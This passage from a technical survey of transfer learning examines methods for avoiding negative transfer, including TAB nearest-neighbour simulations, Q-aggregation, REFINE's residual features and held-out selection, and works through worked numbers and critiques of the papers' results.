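The third method is a form of held-out selection in which one candidate, τ = 0, is the target-only rule. Fan and colleagues prove that it adds an error term with the same exponent as before, up to logarithmic factors, and conjecture that this term matters little in practice. The provider should again count errors only on labels that it did not use to fit η̂_Q.

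### Simulations of the boundary rule

The nearest-neighbour simulations used 200 target examples, 1,000 source examples and 50,000 test examples. Two features were spread uniformly over a square, and

η_Q(x) = 1/2 + (1/10) sin(2π(x₁ + x₂)).

Even the Bayes classifier is right only 56.4% of the time on this problem. Fan and colleagues compared TAB with separate nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on target data, source data and the two pooled, and with Cai and Wei's weighted nearest-neighbour classifier.

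One design made the source labels more decisive than the target's but subtracted an amount Δ from their strength. In the simpler of its two versions, the source favoured the right label everywhere at Δ = 0 and the wrong label everywhere once Δ exceeded 0.2. The values of Δ went up to 0.6. In the other design, the source favoured the wrong label in only part of the square.

With a reliable source, TAB was more accurate than a classifier trained on target data alone. With an unreliable source, it was much more accurate than the source-only, pooled and weighted classifiers, and it largely kept the accuracy of the target-only classifier. Fan and colleagues report the accuracies only in plots.

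The number of neighbours affects when the source classifier is used. Fan and colleagues' formula gives 14 neighbours for 200 target examples, although they report using 31. With 14 neighbours, the closest estimates to 1/2 other than exact ties are 0.071 away, so a threshold of 0.05 would use the source classifier only for exact ties.

They also tested logistic regression with 200 target and 500 source examples, rotating the source coefficients away from the target's. TAB did well at small angles and kept some accuracy at large ones, where the source-only and pooled models suffered negative transfer. However, many of the rotations were smaller than stated. Under the paper's formula, a stated angle of 0.8 radians is actually about 0.33, because the source vector is already three times as long as the target's before the perpendicular component is added.

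Chen and Feng's target-checked selector also relies on target data outside a band around the boundary, but it accepts or rejects the source-assisted classifier as a whole.

### Averaging predictions

A convex combination averages the candidates' predictions using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two classifiers that output only labels, this is the same as choosing the one with more weight, because its label is used whenever they disagree. If they output probabilities, the average can differ from both.

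Suppose the provider measures squared error, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the label. Let e_Q and e_P be the held-out squared errors of a target-only and a source filter, and let D be the average squared difference between their predictions. With weight w on the source filter, the combination has an error of

(1 − w)e_Q + w·e_P − w(1 − w)D.

The first two terms are the weighted average of the separate errors. The last is the gain from averaging, which is largest when the filters make very different predictions.

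In an extreme case, one filter gives every message a spam probability of 0 and the other gives every message a probability of 1. If 52% of messages are spam, their squared errors are 0.52 and 0.48. With 100 held-out labels, the provider would choose the worse filter about a third of the time. The equal-weight average of the two filters predicts 0.5 for every message and has an error of 0.25, so the provider does not need to know which filter is better.

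*Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* states that picking a single function from a set is generally not optimal. *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (2013) states that the smallest achievable extra error, relative to the best single candidate, is of order 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the sample size, for losses that curve upwards strongly enough, such as squared error.

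Q-aggregation chooses the weights that minimise

(1 − ν) × (error of the combination) + ν × (weighted average of the separate errors),

where ν lies between 0 and 1. (The general method can also include a term that favours some candidates in advance.) At ν = 0 this would be an ordinary search for the best convex combination. At ν = 1 it would put all the weight on the candidate with the lowest error. Intermediate values allow averaging but discourage combinations of very different candidates unless their errors are similar.

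The table compares the three approaches when e_Q is 0.16, e_P is 0.17 and D is 0.04.

| Method | Weight on source | Held-out squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one candidate | 0 | 0.160 |
| Q-aggregation, ν = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.155 |
| Best convex combination | 0.375 | 0.154 |

If e_P were 0.18, Q-aggregation would give the source filter no weight, while the best convex combination would still give it a weight of 0.25. The best convex combination always has the lowest error on the held-out labels, but part of its advantage may come from fitting random variation in those labels.

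An older method, exponential weighting, makes each candidate's weight fall exponentially as its error rises. *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012) explains that this achieves the optimal rate on average, but not with high probability, so an unlucky sample can lead to a much larger loss. Q-aggregation was designed to fix this. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) states that combining just two candidates can be enough for the optimal rate. It also describes optimal high-probability guarantees for regression with random features as an open question, although the 2013 paper aimed to provide them for losses of the kind above.

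These results do not apply directly to classification error. A filter's excess classification risk can be as large as twice the square root of its excess squared error, so an excess squared error of 0.0025 allows an excess risk of up to 0.10. Choosing a source by squared error can also lead to the wrong choice, as in the earlier comparison between a moved boundary and weaker labels.

### Adding a target encoder to source features

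REFINE (Residual Feature Integration) combines source and target information inside a neural network. In *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) freeze a network trained on source data and use its last layer before the output to compute source features f(x) for each example x. A target encoder, usually a smaller network, computes additional features h(x). A final classifier takes both sets of features as input, and training on target labels changes only the encoder and this classifier. The method needs the source network but not the source data.

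If the source features are useful, the encoder only has to add the information they lack. The final classifier can give no weight to useless source features and use only the encoder's output, much as if the provider had trained a network from scratch.

The main theorem covers regression. It assumes that the outcome is a function f*(x) plus normally distributed noise, and that x has d components. The prediction is a weighted sum of the p source features plus a multiple of the encoder's output. The theorem measures squared error and assumes that training finds the exact minimum. It also requires the residual, the part of f* that the best weighted sum of source features leaves unexplained, to have smoothness β. Let ρ* be the size of the residual, by a measure that includes how sharply it varies. If the user matches the encoder's capacity to ρ*, the expected excess error is at most, up to constants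 and logarithms,

ρ*^(2d/(2β+d)) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n,

where n is the number of target examples. The first term is the cost of learning the residual, and the second is the cost of weighting the source features.

With d = 3 and β = 1.5, the expression is ρ*/√n + p/n. For 10,000 target examples and 10 source features, it equals 0.002 if the source features leave a residual of 0.1. If they explain nothing and the residual is 1, it equals 0.011, compared with 0.010 for a network trained from scratch. Useless features can therefore do slight harm under this rate.

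The p/n term is not always small. In the main image experiments, the source network supplies 2,560 features and there are 4,000 target examples, so p/n is 0.64. Since f* lies between −1 and 1, always predicting zero would have an excess error of at most 1. The theorem is therefore of little use for predicting how well REFINE should do in these experiments.

### Tests of REFINE

Both multi-source tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Xu and colleagues trained one network on each of eight separate subsets of 2,000 images, which served as the sources. The naive method joined the eight networks' features and trained a classifier on them, without a target encoder. In one test, half of the labels were corrupted. In the other, the learning rate was very low, so each training step changed the network only slightly. The table gives accuracies with all eight sources.

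| Test | No transfer | Naive combination | REFINE | REFINE's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% corrupted labels | 49.3% | 48.2% | 52.5% | −3.2 |
| Low learning rate | 30.16% | 22.53% | 34.09% | −3.93 |

The naive method caused negative transfer in both tests, while REFINE improved on the baseline. But all the sources came from the same dataset, so the tests covered poor training and unreliable labels but no deliberate boundary drift. The baseline's 30.16% in the second test suggests that the low learning rate held back the target network. If so, REFINE's 34.09% may be well below what a properly trained target-only network would reach.

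The single-source experiments include clearer successes and failures. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after training on different sources. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. A linear probe trains only a final classifier on the frozen source features.

| Source | No transfer | Linear probe | Discriminator gate | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% of labels changed | 56.1% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
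| CIFAR-10, 80% of labels changed | 56.6% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 56.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 54.4% |

With 80% of the source labels changed, REFINE matched the target-only network, while the linear probe and the discriminator gate fell by more than 35 points. But in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the gate prevented nearly all the harm from heavily corrupted labels, so its protection may depend on the implementation.

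With CIFAR-100 as the source, REFINE did 2.2 points worse than the target-only network. The reported variation was less than 0.4 points for each method, so this is probably a real case of negative transfer. REFINE had higher accuracy than the target-only network on the other six natural source-target pairs, which included drawings, handwritten digits and product reviews.

Xu and colleagues also tested two small networks on four tabular datasets after changing 80% of the source labels. REFINE had lower accuracy than the target-only network in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. Most of these differences are within the reported variation, but they don't support a claim that REFINE never does harm.

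### What "no negative transfer" means in a theorem

Taken literally, "no negative transfer" means that the gap is never positive. A method that ignores the source meets this requirement but never benefits from it.

A cautious form of held-out selection limits the chance of switching to a worse classifier, and the limit doesn't depend on unknown constants. The provider keeps the target-only candidate unless a source-based one is significantly better on held-out messages. The test uses only the messages on which exactly one of the two is right. If the source-based candidate is no better overall, it is right on each of these with a probability of at most 1/2. Given 10 such messages, the chance that it is right on at least 9 is then at most 1.1%, and the chance that it is right on at least 8 is at most 5.5%. A provider that tests one source-based candidate at the 5% level therefore has at most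 a 5% chance of switching to a worse one. However, the test will often reject sources that would have helped a little.

Most theorems about avoiding negative transfer are weaker, because they compare rates:

| Method | What the guarantee limits | How much worse than target-only it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among 3 candidates, 100 held-out labels | classification risk, with 95% confidence | 0.31 above the target-only candidate |
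| Transfer Around Boundary | worst-case average excess risk | a constant times a power of a logarithm |
| REFINE | worst-case average squared error | a constant times logarithms |

For TAB, the logarithmic factor is ln(n)^(1+α), where n is the larger sample size. With 1,000 source examples and α = 1, this factor is about 48, so the theorem allows an excess risk 48 times the target-only rate, ignoring constants. The simulations suggest the actual loss is much smaller, but the theorem does not rule out negative transfer at any particular sample size.

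REFINE's worst-case guarantee compares each method's highest error over a set of functions. On a particular function, the target-only network may do much better than its worst case, and REFINE may not. Xu and colleagues also prove a result for a single fixed function, but it allows an extra error that shrinks to zero at an unspecified rate. If the target-only error is shrinking too, the extra error could be many times larger than the target-only error.

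The same limits apply outside classification. In *Transfer Learning Meets Functional Linear Regression*, Hu and Lin (2025) predict a number from a whole curve, such as a day's temperature readings. The paper is subtitled "No Negative Transfer under Posterior Drift", and they prove that their estimator converges at least as fast as the target-only one. But achieving this rate requires setting the estimator according to how far the sources are from the target, which is normally unknown. When the curves themselves may be distributed differently between source and target, they aggregate estimators and support this approach with simulations and real data.

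### The cost of setting labels aside

Held-out selection protects against choosing a classifier worse than the target-only candidate, but that candidate trains on only some of the target labels because the rest are held out for selection. The proper baseline trains on all of them, so the chosen classifier can be worse than the baseline even if selection always picks the best candidate.

Suppose a user has labelled 200 messages, and a filter trained on all of them has an excess risk of 10 percentage points, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. Suppose also that on 20% of messages, exactly one of two candidates is right. The table shows the approximate losses in percentage points.

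| Labels held out | Loss from training on fewer labels | Largest average loss from a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

Holding out half of the labels makes the choice more reliable, but the smaller training set raises risk far more than the better choice lowers it. If the target-only candidate wins, the provider can undo this increase by refitting that filter on all 200 labels. If a source-based candidate wins, its advantage may come partly from the target-only candidate having fewer labels to train on.

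Cross-validation reduces this problem by using every label for both training and comparison at different times, as Trans-GLM does with its three-way split. With ten parts, each target-only candidate trains on 180 of the 200 labels, and all 200 contribute to the comparison. The choice will often be better, but the simple Hoeffding guarantee no longer applies, because the estimates come from ten slightly different filters, none of which is the final one, and their errors are not independent.
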